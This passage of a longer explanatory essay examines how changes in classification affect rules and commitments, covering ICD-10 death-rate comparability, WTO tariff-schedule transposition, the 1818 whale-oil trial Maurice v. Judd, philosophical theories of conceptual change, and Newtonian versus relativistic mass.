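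The ratios also come from deaths in 1996 and can go out of date as the mix of causes changes. Between 1996 and 1998, recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose by 6 per cent, from 21,397 to 22,725, while deaths from presenile dementia rose by 32 per cent, from 11,877 to 15,672. ICD-10 counts nearly all of the presenile dementia deaths as Alzheimer's deaths. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease would have been at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for deaths in 1999. Multiplying a 1998 baseline by the final ratio of 1.58 would have left it too low, so the disease would have seemed to spread suddenly.

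### Targets left as they were

Leaving the cancer target unadjusted would have done little harm. The 1998 baseline was 204.3 in the new coding, so reaching 159.9 would have required a 21.7 per cent reduction instead of 21 per cent. For COPD, the required reduction would have risen from about 50 to 52 per cent. The programme did leave the target for deaths from poisoning unchanged at 1.5 per 100,000 when the baseline rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The ratio for poisoning, 1.0365, accounts for most of that rise.

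The new coding would have distorted a target for Alzheimer's disease much more. If officials had aimed to cut the 1998 death rate by 20 per cent and then not adjusted the target figure, meeting it under the new coding would have required a cut of about half.

For pneumonia, the error would have been in the opposite direction. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 31 per cent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary ratio gives 64,144, so the comparable fall was 0.7 per cent. A ten-year target to reduce these deaths by 30 per cent would have been met in the first year, almost entirely because of the reclassification.

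## Tariff promises carried through revisions of the product list

US health officials could restate their death-rate targets without anyone's permission. A government that has promised to limit a tariff has less freedom, because other countries' exporters lose money if the promise changes.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise each other maximum tariffs, product by product. Each member lists its maximums, called bound rates, in a schedule of concessions. In the WTO staff paper *The Harmonized System*, Yu (2008) counts 123 schedules with more than 700,000 lines in total.

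The schedules identify products by codes from the Harmonized System, a classification maintained by a separate body, the World Customs Organization (WCO). The code for oranges is 0805.10, where 08 is the chapter, 0805 is the heading for citrus fruit, and the last two digits identify oranges. Countries may add digits to create finer national lines. The code determines what a promise covers. Feichtner's *The Administration of the Vocabulary of International Trade* gives the example of white chocolate, which contains no cocoa and is classified as sugar confectionery, so a promise about chocolate does not apply to it.

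The WCO revises the system every four to six years as products and trade change. Customs officers then use the new codes, but the tariff promises remain written in the old ones until someone translates them.

### The duty to leave promises unchanged

Article II of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids a member to charge more than its schedule allows and makes the schedules part of the treaty. Feichtner points out that a member therefore cannot change its schedule on its own, even to renumber a line.

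The GATT countries set the standard for translating tariff promises in 1983, when they decided to move their schedules to the Harmonized System, which took effect in 1988. A government could alter an existing promise only if keeping it would make the national tariff unduly complex, and the change was not to involve a "significant or arbitrary increase of customs duties collected on a particular product". The WTO's *Procedure for the Introduction of Harmonized System 2017 Changes to Schedules* (2016) says that, "to the extent possible", the scope of the concessions "shall remain unchanged". Whoever prepares the translation must flag any line whose scope may have changed.

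This standard preserves verdicts, since each product should face the same maximum tariff as before. It applies regardless of why the negotiators agreed to that maximum.

### From old codes to new ones

The WTO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, describe their method in the WTO's *Transposition of Members' CTS Files to the HS 2012 Nomenclature* (2016). For each new code, they collect every old national line that might belong under it. If all these lines carry the same promise, a computer program combines them. If the promises differ, a person compares the product descriptions and decides which lines belong there. The 2012 revision included all four kinds of change:

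| Change | Goods | Old codes | New codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Fruit mixtures | 2008.92 | 2008.97 |
| Split | Durum wheat | 1001.10 | 1001.11 (seed), 1001.19 (other) |
| Merge | Electric clock movements | 9109.11 (for alarm clocks), 9109.19 (other) | 9109.10 |
| Complex | Horses, asses, mules and hinnies | 0101.10 (pure-bred breeding animals), 0101.90 (other) | 0101.21 (pure-bred breeding horses), 0101.29 (other horses), 0101.30 (asses), 0101.90 (other) |

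For the fruit mixtures, the staff replace the first six digits and keep any national digits that follow.

In one illustrative schedule, durum wheat has three lines, with a maximum tariff of 5 per cent for animal feed, 5 per cent for sowing and 4 per cent for other durum wheat. The revised product list has two codes, one for seed and 1001.19 for the rest. A program working from the codes alone would put all three old lines under both new codes, but a person can see that only wheat for sowing belongs under seed. The seed code then gets a rate of 5 per cent, and 1001.19 keeps two national lines, at 5 per cent for feed and 4 per cent for other wheat. If all three old rates had been 5 per cent, nobody would have needed to sort the lines, because a mistake would not have changed any duty.

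When the codes for clock movements merge, the old national lines can move under the new code with their old rates. Asses are harder to handle because their new code draws on both old codes. If a country had one maximum rate for pure-bred breeding animals and another for the rest, the new code needs two lines to keep both.

### Merging products with different maximums

Sometimes a member cannot avoid combining lines with different rates. The WTO procedure gives four ways to set the new rate:

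- Apply the lowest of the old rates to the whole of the new line.
- Apply the rate of the old line with the majority of trade.
- Apply the trade-weighted average of the old rates.
- Apply the arithmetic average of the old rates, where there is no basis for reasonably accurate trade allocations.

The procedure also mentions the mode, the rate that occurs most often among the old lines, which the Secretariat had suggested using for special cases. A member must state which method it used for each line, and must explain its choice unless it chose the lowest rate. If it used the majority of trade or the weighted average, it must also supply the last three years of available import data.

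Suppose a country has promised to charge tariffs of at most 4 per cent on alarm-clock movements and 12 per cent on other electric clock movements. It imports $20 million of the alarm-clock movements, all from country X, and $80 million of the others, all from country Y. The table assumes that the country always charges the maximum and that its imports stay the same.

| Method | New maximum | Effect on X's exporters | Effect on Y's exporters | Duty collected |
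|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lines | 4% and 12% | None | None | $10.4 million |
| Lowest rate | 4% | None | 8 points lower | $4.0 million |
| Majority of trade | 12% | 8 points higher | None | $12.0 million |
| Weighted average | 10.4% | 6.4 points higher | 1.6 points lower | $10.4 million |
| Arithmetic average | 8% | 4 points higher | 4 points lower | $8.0 million |

Each rate occurs once, so there is no mode. If the old schedule had divided the other movements into two lines, both at 12 per cent, the mode would be 12 and the arithmetic average would rise to about 9.3. The results of both methods depend on how finely the old schedule happened to divide the goods.

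The weighted average, the calculation that gave category C its 0.8 points, preserves the total duty. But it raises the duty on X's goods from $0.8 million to about $2.1 million, which is hard to reconcile with the 1983 rule against significant increases on a particular product. Only the lowest rate is sure to keep the promise to every exporter, which may be why a member that chooses it does not have to explain its choice. Under that rate, the importing government gives up its right to charge Y's exporters 12 per cent.

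If the country had been charging a tariff of only 3 per cent on everything, none of these methods would cost X's exporters anything at first, but three of them would still leave X with less protection against a later tariff increase.

Vallipuram's *Guidelines for Transposing Tariff Commitments* applies three of the four methods for setting a new rate to Samoa's schedule under PACER Plus, a trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and several Pacific islands. The 2022 revision of the product list moved some pesticides and disinfectants into an existing code. Seven of the nine old lines involved had a rate of 8 per cent, and two had 5 per cent. With invented import figures, the new rate is 8 per cent if it follows the rate that covered most of the trade, 7.4 per cent by the weighted average and 7.3 per cent by the arithmetic average. The fourth method, which takes the lowest old rate,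 would give 5 per cent.

In this example, the line with the "majority" of trade has only $69 million of the $549 million total. The weights are also doubtful, because eight of the nine lines come from old codes that moved only in part, yet the calculation counts all imports under those codes. WTO staff describe the same difficulty, since trade statistics often do not separate out the part of a line that moves. PACER Plus also requires that revisions leave market access unimpaired, and a rise from 5 to 7.4 per cent on some insecticides would seem to break that rule.

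The Secretariat proposed using the mode, the most common of the old rates, for goods such as sanitary towels and nappies. Until 2012, the Harmonized System classified these goods by material under 19 codes. The 2012 revision brought them together under one heading, 9619. Two of the old codes moved whole and kept their rates. In the Secretariat's illustration, 13 of the other 17 had a rate of zero and the rest had rates of 2, 3, 5 and 5 per cent, so the new line became duty-free. The Secretariat preferred the mode to an average because an average can create a rate that the country has never used.

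### Keeping the old distinction

A member can avoid choosing among these methods by adding digits to the new code and giving each group of goods its own national tariff line. This is the normal solution under the WTO procedure when old rates differ. It works as long as customs officers can tell the goods apart from a written description.

The WTO's *A Procedure for the Introduction of Harmonized System 2002 Changes to Schedules* (2005) gives the example of a country whose maximum tariff was 10 per cent on domestic rabbits and 20 per cent on pigeons and all remaining animals under the code for "other live animals". The 2002 revision split that code into eight, and rabbits came under "other mammals". The new schedule therefore has one line for domestic rabbits at 10 per cent and another for the remaining mammals at 20 per cent. Pigeons lost their separate line because other birds had the same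 rate.

A line kept in this way can become useful again. Yu writes that the 2002 revision abolished the separate code for asses, mules and hinnies because there was little trade in them, and split them between a code for pure-bred breeding animals and a code for others. In Yu's example, their rate had been 5 per cent, while pure-bred horses had 10 and other horses 20, so an exact translation kept a 5 per cent line under each new code. The 2012 revision gave asses a separate code again. A country could then take the 5 per cent rate for that code from its existing schedule, provided it had kept the separate lines instead of averaging them with the horse rates.

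Keeping every distinction makes schedules hard to use. According to Yu, the codes for chemical waste and paper in the 2002 revision needed descriptions that were hard to understand, and some of the resulting lines covered little or no trade. The Secretariat now proposes to drop some minor distinctions. In its example, the 2012 revision abolished the code for rye flour, so the Secretariat discards the 10 per cent rate for rye flour and applies the zero rate for other cereal flours. It would not do this if the country still listed rye flour separately in the tariff it actually charges, at a rate above the new maximum.

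Some agreements are easier to translate because they state what the goods are for. Yu compares two agreements that abolish duties on listed products. The information technology agreement defines many of its products by code. In 2007, five new codes for machinery that makes semiconductors and flat screens also included some goods outside the agreement, so an exact translation had to mark the codes as partly covered and add complicated descriptions. The civil aircraft agreement also lists codes, but it covers only goods for use in civil aircraft or flight trainers. When the code for a plastic tube changes, the staff can substitute the new code, and the agreement still covers the same tubes because of the condition about use.

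### Drafts, objections and waivers

Members originally translated their own schedules, and many sent in nothing. In 2005 the WTO asked its Secretariat to prepare the drafts for developing countries, and the 2016 procedure extends this to every member that does not choose to prepare its own.

The member concerned has 60 days to approve the draft or comment on it. The Secretariat then posts the file at least six weeks before an informal meeting of the Committee on Market Access, where any other member can question it. When no objections remain, the committee approves the file and the Secretariat circulates the changes for certification. If nobody objects within three months, the WTO's Director-General certifies them and they become legally binding. The Secretariat circulated Djibouti's file for the 2022 edition, the WTO's *G/MA/TAR/RS/728* (2026), on 12 February 2026, and the certification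 letter followed on 18 May.

If a translation reduces the value of a promise, the member that made it must renegotiate it under GATT's Article XXVIII. Countries that originally negotiated the promise or are principal suppliers of the product have the right to take part. If the importing country in the clock example chose 12 per cent, X could ask for a lower tariff on another product.

A country that adopts the new codes at home before its schedule is ready risks breaching Article II. The WTO's General Council therefore grants waivers, which suspend the article as far as necessary. Feichtner reports that 23 of the 35 waiver decisions in 2001 concerned the Harmonized System. While a waiver lasts, other members may suspend promises they negotiated with the country holding it if they think that country has not offered enough compensation.

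The right to object has sometimes halted the process. From 1986, members could enter a general reservation without naming products, because 90 days was too short to study all the files. After the 1996 revision, many members did not supply the details, so neither renegotiation nor certification could go ahead. Switzerland and Norway took the problem to a higher body, the Council for Trade in Goods. Its chairman announced that reservations without details would lapse after a deadline. According to Feichtner, members then specified most of their reservations and the rest lapsed, although the chairman's statement was not a formal decision.

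### Years behind the product list

According to Yu, only 46 members had certified schedules for the 1996 edition by early 2008. For the 2002 edition, 35 members had submitted changes under the original procedure. After the Secretariat took over most of the drafting, it translated 80 schedules by the end of 2007, of which 22 had been certified.

Some files are still very late. The WTO's online register, *HS Transpositions*, shows that China's file for the 2002 edition entered the certification procedure only in March 2019. The file is now listed as "certified", last updated in February 2026. South Korea's file for the 2012 edition entered the procedure in January 2026.

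The register lists 536 translations under the current certification procedure. Of these, 529 are certified, 4 are under reservation, 2 are in the three-month waiting period and 1 is withdrawn. A further 87 initial translations bring the total to 623. The WTO's *1980 Procedures*, which also covers other changes to schedules, lists 745 files, with 15 under reservation. Subtracting the 536 translations leaves 209 other changes, 11 of them under reservation. That is about 5 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent of the translations. But members can settle objections in committee before a file reaches this stage, so the register does not show how many translations they disputed.

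The newest edition takes effect on 1 January 2028. The WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments*, published on 21 January 2026, announced that the changes had been accepted. The 299 sets of amendments create 428 subheadings and delete 172, leaving 5,852 in total. According to the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, the review took six years instead of the usual five because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the WCO is using the two years before the start date to prepare tables linking the 2022 codes to the new ones.

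One new heading is for dietary supplements, which customs authorities have long found hard to classify as either food or medicine. A country with different maximum tariffs for food and medicine will have to keep separate lines for supplements or choose a rule for merging them. The US International Trade Commission has already asked for proposals for the following edition of the list, planned for 2033, in its *WCO Eighth Review Cycle*.

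### Whether the translation changes the obligation

Feichtner distinguishes formal changes to a schedule from substantive ones. Every translation is a formal change, because the schedule is part of a treaty. A translation is also substantive if it affects the value of a promise, as when it merges two products with different maximums, or a product that has a maximum with one that has none. Giving fruit mixtures a new number doesn't change a country's obligations, but replacing maximums of 4 and 12 per cent with a single maximum of 10.4 per cent changes its obligations to both X and Y.

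Members may not know which kind of change a file contains until they examine it. In Feichtner's account, this uncertainty gives them a shared interest in good checking procedures. Once members can detect the changes that would harm their interests, they are willing to leave the technical work to the Secretariat.

Feichtner also finds the legal basis for the procedures unclear. The decisions cite two articles of the WTO Agreement, but neither authorizes binding rules of this kind. In practice the procedures rest on consensus, so any member can veto their adoption.

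Poorer countries are less able to use these protections because they often lack the staff to review every file and attend every informal meeting. Feichtner argues that the Secretariat's help with poorer countries' schedules mainly benefits other members, since it ensures that those countries' promises carry over correctly. Feichtner's evidence comes mostly from the public minutes of formal meetings, so it cannot show how often a poorer country missed a change that hurt its exporters.

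The rules for members that do not respond have also become stricter. Under the 2005 WTO procedure, a developing country that had not responded to its draft had to approve the file in writing before it could be certified. Under the 2016 procedure, the file of a member that has not responded goes forward unless the member enters a reservation within one month of the committee's approval and gives specific reasons within the next two months. A government could therefore become bound by a translation that none of its own officials had checked.

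An exporting country can object just by showing that the maximum tariff on its goods has gone up, whereas the experts who converted AHRQ's hospital indicators had to work out what the original designers wanted. X has a strong incentive to notice that its maximum has risen from 4 to 10.4 per cent, but Y has no reason to report that its own has fallen, so the importing country has to catch that mistake itself. A small supplier may notice a loss and still have no right to join the renegotiation.

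The parties can also agree to give up the original promise. X might accept 12 per cent on alarm-clock movements in exchange for a lower tariff on watches, even if its clockmakers would rather have kept the 4 per cent.

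## The 1818 trial over whether whale oil was fish oil

In December 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a law requiring the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. A merchant had refused to have such oil inspected, and naturalists no longer counted whales as fish. Trade officials try to translate a tariff schedule before anyone relies on the new version, but this jury had to interpret the law after a dispute over its wording had begun.

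The historian of science D. Graham Burnett recounts the case, *Maurice v. Judd*, in *Trying Leviathan* (2007). Much of the argument survives because William Sampson, one of the lawyers, published a report of the trial in 1819.

### Three barrels of oil

The legislature had passed the law to protect the public from contaminated oil, according to *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts. Sellers had to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded, and an inspector could claim a penalty of $25 a barrel from anyone who did not comply. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant and candle maker, bought three uninspected barrels of oil from sperm whales. James Maurice, the inspector, sued for $75.

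Judd's defence relied on a recent change in zoology. In Najafi's interview *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (2008), Burnett explains that naturalists had begun sorting animals by their bones and organs instead of mainly by their outward features. A whale looks and lives like a fish, but its fin contains the bones of a hand. Lateral's *When Whales Were Fish* recounts that the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus at first left whales among the fish, although he knew that they had lungs and bore live young. In the 1750s he moved them to the mammals because they suckle their young.

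The main witness for Judd was Samuel Mitchill, whom Burnett (2009) calls the most prominent American naturalist of his time. Mitchill testified that a whale was "no more a fish than a man". He also said that manufacturers and artisans treated whale oil and fish oil as different goods, so the defence relied on trade practice as well as anatomy.

Maurice's lawyers admitted that naturalists classed whales as mammals but denied that this settled the case. Sampson challenged Mitchill's expertise and stressed that naturalists disagreed about how to classify animals, as Ritvo reports in *All the Fish of the Sea*, a review of Burnett's book. John Anthon told the jurors to interpret the law by "common and popular usage" rather than by the opinions of naturalists. Losee Van Ostrand, a leather dealer, testified that "fish oil" meant every kind of marine oil. The two whalemen who testified disagreed.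 A veteran captain named Preserved Fish said that whales were not fish, while the other said that people in the industry had always called them fish.

Anthon also warned that if a court let Mitchill redefine "fish", he might return with an orangutan and argue that it was a man and entitled to vote. Burnett reads this as an allusion to New York's fierce debate over whether free black men should vote. As an argument about interpretation, the warning shows only that a court cannot adopt a scientific classification for every word in every law. A judge could accept Mitchill's account of fish and still reject an orangutan's claim to vote, because a voting law and an oil law have different purposes.

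### Two purposes for one law

The lawsuit was a test case between rival trades. According to Ritvo, tanners used the oil to dress leather and wanted it inspected, while the merchants who sold whale oil did not.

One witness said he had known of frauds in whale oil and thought inspection would end them. On this view, the law was meant to protect buyers of any oil from the sea, and exempting Judd would leave some of them unprotected. But Shapiro, in another review of *Trying Leviathan*, traces the law to complaints about adulterated fish liver oil. If that was the only problem the legislators wanted to solve, inspecting Judd's barrels would not have helped.

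The narrower purpose doesn't clearly favour Judd, however. Van Ostrand testified that when tanners could not get liver oil they used others, "whale and all mixed together". If a merchant could turn an inspector away by saying that a barrel held whale oil, the inspector could not check whether it held diluted liver oil. A legislature that cared only about liver oil might still have wanted inspectors to open every barrel.

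The jurors had to infer the law's purpose from witnesses with money at stake, whereas the National Quality Forum would have required the owner of a hospital measure to state the measure's intent. The jurors took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, the presiding judge, delayed his decision because the legislature was considering a bill on inspection. The bill became law and limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this to confirm that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused the request. Maurice resigned because the inspector's post was no longer worth much.

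Riker's inference is weak. Legislators may narrow a law because it covered too much, but they may also rewrite one because a jury misread it or because they changed their minds. Marcus (2018), in *Whales on trial*, reports that whale-oil merchants lobbied for the exemption after the verdict, so the new law may be better evidence of the merchants' influence in 1819 than of what anyone intended in 1818.

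### Whether the jurors made a mistake

Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists did not discover that whales are not fish. Earlier speakers had used "fish" without settling whether it included animals that lived in the sea but breathed air. Zoologists made the word more precise by excluding such animals, and they could have made it precise in another way without getting any fact wrong. LaPorte therefore disagrees with what most people today would say, that the jurors were wrong about whales even if they were right about the law.

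LaPorte gives a similar account of jade. Chinese carvers had worked one mineral, nephrite, for thousands of years before large amounts of another, jadeite, arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. People came to call both minerals jade. They could instead have decided to use the word only for nephrite without being wrong about either mineral.

LaPorte accepts that anatomists made discoveries. In a letter of May 1820, which the Headliners Foundation reprints in *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), Mitchill listed the features of a whale killed off Sandy Hook, including its eyelids, its ear passage and the arm bones inside its fins. He thought they settled the question forever. On LaPorte's view, they show what whales are like, but not whether "fish" must exclude such animals.

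If "fish" was vague in this way, its meaning did not require either verdict, and the jurors needed some other reason to choose. But it is unclear whether the word was vague about whales in particular. Neither Van Ostrand nor Mitchill hesitated over it. When two groups use a word confidently but differently, each may have its own precise meaning for it rather than sharing a vague one.

The philosopher John Dupré gives Maurice firmer support in *Are Whales Fish?*. He holds that whales used to be fish and no longer are, because what counts as a fish depends on how people use an everyday word. He thinks people changed their usage for a bad reason, the belief that science had proved them wrong. The supposedly scientific category of fish covers jawless fish such as lampreys, cartilaginous fish such as sharks, and bony fish such as salmon. But a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related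 to each other than either is to a lamprey. Teachers could have called whales "mammalian fish", and children would still have learned that whales suckle their young.

This makes the verdict correct for 1818, provided that the jurors were right about common usage. It would also make the same verdict wrong today, even though whales and their oil have not changed.

Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, considers usage an insufficient test of a category. A school photographer sorts children by height and a cook sorts them by diet, and neither system is the correct one. Taylor accepts a category if it serves people's interest in it and no rival serves that interest better. "Fish" fails this test in biology because biologists usually prefer groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants, and the usual list of fish leaves out the four-legged animals that descend from them.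 Taylor argues that modern biology therefore has no category for fish and doesn't classify whales as non-fish, just as it doesn't classify a painting as ugly by having no category for beautiful ones.

Whalemen had a category that would pass Taylor's test. Burnett told Najafi that American whalers of the 1820s and 1830s generally kept the word "whale" for species they could profitably hunt. A logbook might record plenty of finbacks, which are among the largest whales, "but no whales". This usage worked well for reporting a day's prospects, though it was a poor way to classify animals.

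By the same standard, the best category for the inspection law is the one that catches the most bad oil for the least trouble. That might be all marine oil or only liver oil, depending on which oils the frauds involved. It is unlikely to be oil from animals with gills, since tanners have no reason to care whether the animal had them. Taylor's test is a better guide for a legislature than for a jury, though, because jurors have to apply the category in the law even when they can think of a more useful one.

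Mark Sainsbury's short paper *Fishy Business* (2014) drew philosophers of language into the case. They have since argued over whether the jurors said something false or used "fish" in a sense that made their verdict true. In *On whales and fish* (2020), Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña find both of these contradictory answers plausible. Experts had good grounds for saying that whales were not fish, but a well-established use of the word included them. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña try to explain this tension without deciding which side was right.

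### Replacing "fish" with a better concept

The trial became known abroad, and two British philosophers drew different lessons from the question of whether a whale is a fish. In Burnett's account, William Whewell was content to let whalemen and scientists keep their separate ways of talking. John Stuart Mill wanted everyone to converge on the categories that someone would choose if they knew everything about the objects and had no particular interest in any of their features. An oil inspector doesn't fit that description, because the job requires an interest in one feature above all.

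Rudolf Carnap used the same animals to explain how a concept can improve. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he calls the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one "explication", and sets four requirements for the new concept:

- **Similarity.** People can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
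- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap takes the everyday word "fish" to have meant roughly an animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced this with a concept he calls *Piscis*, a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. *Piscis* is much narrower, so it does poorly on similarity to the everyday concept. Zoologists preferred it because the animals it covers have far more in common than animals that live in water do. Someone who learns that an animal is a *Piscis* can infer a good deal about its heart, blood and young.

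Like LaPorte, Carnap denies that zoologists corrected a factual error when they stopped classifying whales as fish. He says they changed the rules of language. In his view, an explication can be more or less satisfactory, depending on what people want to use it for, but it cannot be true or false.

The New York legislators had different work to do, and at least three ways to make "fish oil" more exact:

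| Replacement for "fish oil" | Judd's barrels | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil from any *Piscis* | Exempt | Agrees with zoology | Anatomy says little about whether a seller has diluted the oil |
| Oil from any animal that lives in the sea | Inspected | Matches the tanners' usage and covers the reported frauds in whale oil | Costs honest whale-oil merchants time and fees |
| Oil from fish livers | Exempt | Targets the product that prompted complaints | Leaves out other oils that tanners used |

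In 1819 the legislature changed the law's wording from "fish oil" to "liver oil". The new term was narrower and more exact. Whether it was also more fruitful depends on how common fraud was in the other oils.

Carnap's account can help assess that choice, but it gives Judd no defence against the original law, because a merchant can't avoid a penalty by showing that the legislators could have chosen a better concept. The success of *Piscis* in zoology also doesn't make it the best replacement in an oil law.

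### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson raised a more general worry in a 1963 essay on Carnap. He argued that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept does nothing to help someone puzzled by the original, because it changes the subject instead of solving their problem. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

If Strawson is right, Mitchill's testimony was accurate but irrelevant. The legislators had written a rule about what New Yorkers called fish oil. If the jury had applied *Piscis* instead, it would have enforced a rule about a different set of goods, so Strawson's objection supports Maurice's case.

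Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, while a scientific concept is like a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope. Someone who needs thin slices should not insist on the pocketknife. That is a good answer when two people want the same job done, but Maurice and Mitchill wanted different jobs done.

Several philosophers in what is now called conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and redesign of concepts, have since answered Strawson by looking at the purpose a concept serves. Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) asks what purpose these concepts should serve before it proposes definitions. Haslanger wants a concept that helps to identify and fight injustice, so she defines a woman partly by subordinate position in society. Most speakers would not offer that definition, but Haslanger argues that a revised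 concept can still address the concerns that made people want the old one.

Amie Thomasson likewise recommends finding out what function a concept serves, then asking whether people still want it served and whether a changed concept would serve it better. Michael Prinzing, in *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), ties a concept's identity to its function, so a concept can survive a change in what it applies to. If these replies succeed, someone who redefines "fish oil" has not changed the subject as long as the term still serves the same function.

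In the inspection law, the function of the term "fish oil" was to determine which barrels an inspector opened. If inspection was meant to protect buyers of marine oil, Maurice should win even if everyone in New York accepted Mitchill's zoology. If it was meant to stop the adulteration of liver oil, Judd has a case, though a weaker one if merchants could hide bad liver oil in barrels marked "whale". Judging the case by the term's function therefore makes it a dispute about fraud rather than whales, which witnesses from the oil trade were better placed to settle than an anatomist.

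Herman Cappelen doubts that appeals to a word's function can explain much. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he suggests that there may be nothing more informative to say about the function of "salmon" than that people use it to talk about salmon. "Fish" illustrates the difficulty, since Mitchill used the word to sort skeletons and Van Ostrand used it to buy oil. But Cappelen's doubt is weaker for a law than for an ordinary word, because someone proposed the inspection law for a reason, even if the tanners and the merchants later disagreed about what it was.

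Cappelen replies to Strawson that topics are broader than precise meanings. Two people can be talking about fish even if their uses of the word cover slightly different animals, and a word can change what it covers without a change of topic. This explains how Maurice and Judd could disagree instead of talking past each other. It does not help a jury decide between them, because the topic would still be fish whether or not the law covered whales.

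### When the facts behind a law change

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, argues in *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) that if the facts a law's authors took for granted have changed, a judge may have to change how the law applies in order to keep its meaning. The judge first works out what the text meant in its original setting, including those facts, and then looks for the reading that has the same meaning in the present setting.

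Wiretapping is the standard example. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In the 1920s federal agents tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business, without trespassing on his property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered a house or taken any physical object.

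In 1791, officers who wanted to know what people said in private at home usually had to enter the house or get close to it. A rule against trespass therefore protected most private conversation as well as property. The telephone carried conversation out of the house, so the same rule protected much less of it. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented on grounds that Lessig regards as an attempt at translation. The Court reversed its position in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Court held that this was a search even though nothing had entered the booth.

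*Maurice v. Judd* called for little translation in Lessig's sense, because no background fact had changed between the vote and the trial. The law was new, and Linnaeus had classified whales as mammals about 60 years before the legislature passed it. The faithful reading was therefore whatever the legislators had meant, and if they used "fish oil" as the tanners did, Maurice should win.

Lessig's method would matter more if the law had stayed in force unchanged. By 1967, few New Yorkers would have called a whale a fish. If the original law covered whale oil, a judge who followed the new usage would have exempted it even though no one had decided that it no longer needed inspection. A judge who translated the law, as Lessig proposes, would still apply it to whale oil, though the text no longer seemed to include it.

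Suppose, though, that dealers had also begun to sell tanners mineral oil, and that some of them diluted it. A translator who thought the law was meant to protect tanners from bad oil might extend "fish oil" to include mineral oil, while one who thought it was meant to regulate the fishing trade would not. Both could claim to be faithful to the legislators of 1818, who had said nothing that would decide between them.

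Critics object that this leaves too much to the translator, who decides how broadly to state the original aim and which changes in the facts to consider. Michael Klarman, in *Antifidelity* (1997), adds that the people who wrote a rule might have abandoned their aim if they had known of the new facts. If tanners in 1900 had a cheap way to test oil for themselves, the legislators might have preferred no inspections to inspections of every new kind of oil. A translator who updates the means but keeps the aim assumes that the legislators would have kept it too.

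Lessig thinks judges should be humble and avoid translations that require choices they are badly placed to make. How much restraint is reasonable may depend on how easily someone else can change the law. New York's legislators could reconsider their oil law within months, so a jury that kept to common usage did little lasting harm even if it misjudged their purpose. But three-quarters of the states must approve a change to the Fourth Amendment, so a court that waits for one may leave telephone calls unprotected for decades.

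## Newton's "mass" in Einstein's physics

Before Einstein, physicists had no reason to ask which of two quantities "mass" stood for, whereas the whale-oil case arose because New Yorkers already used "fish" in two ways. Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) has two quantities that could each be what Newton called mass. They are almost equal at everyday speeds but differ greatly near the speed of light, so whether a fast body meets a limit on mass written in Newton's terms can depend on which quantity is used.

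When a concept splits into new ones, someone can usually sort the old cases between them. A customs officer can separate durum wheat for sowing from the rest because each grain belongs to one group. Sorting bodies would not help with Newton's "mass", because every body has both of Einstein's quantities.

### Rest mass and relativistic mass

Rest mass, also called proper mass, is what a balance shows when the body sits still on it. It stays the same however fast the body later moves. Relativistic mass is rest mass multiplied by a factor γ, which depends on the body's speed v and the speed of light c:

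γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

For a body at rest, γ is 1. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, it exceeds 1 by about five parts in a billion. At 0.6 of the speed of light it is 1.25, and it grows without limit as v approaches c.

Newton held that a body's mass is constant and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, a body with rest mass m and velocity v has a momentum of γmv. At 0.6c, γ is 1.25, so a 1 kg body has a momentum of 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times the speed of light. Rest mass times velocity gives only 0.60, so rest mass is constant but does not fit Newton's formula for momentum. Relativistic mass, γm, does fit the formula, but it increases from 1 kg at rest to 1.25 kg at 0.6c.

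In relativity, no quantity exactly satisfies both of Newton's claims about mass, that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass does not change with speed. The first claim requires mass to be momentum divided by velocity, which is how *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) defines inertial mass. But that ratio changes with speed, which contradicts the second claim.

### Kuhn's claim that the theories have no common measure

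The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. The word comes from geometry and means "having no common measure". The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

Physicists usually say that Newton's mechanics follows from Einstein's at low speeds. As v becomes small, γ approaches 1 and γmv becomes mv. Kuhn, quoted at length in Norton's *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017), calls this derivation spurious because the resulting formulas look like Newton's but their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass is conserved, he says, whereas Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. Paul Feyerabend added that Newton's mass belongs to the body alone, while relativistic mass depends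 on who is measuring it.

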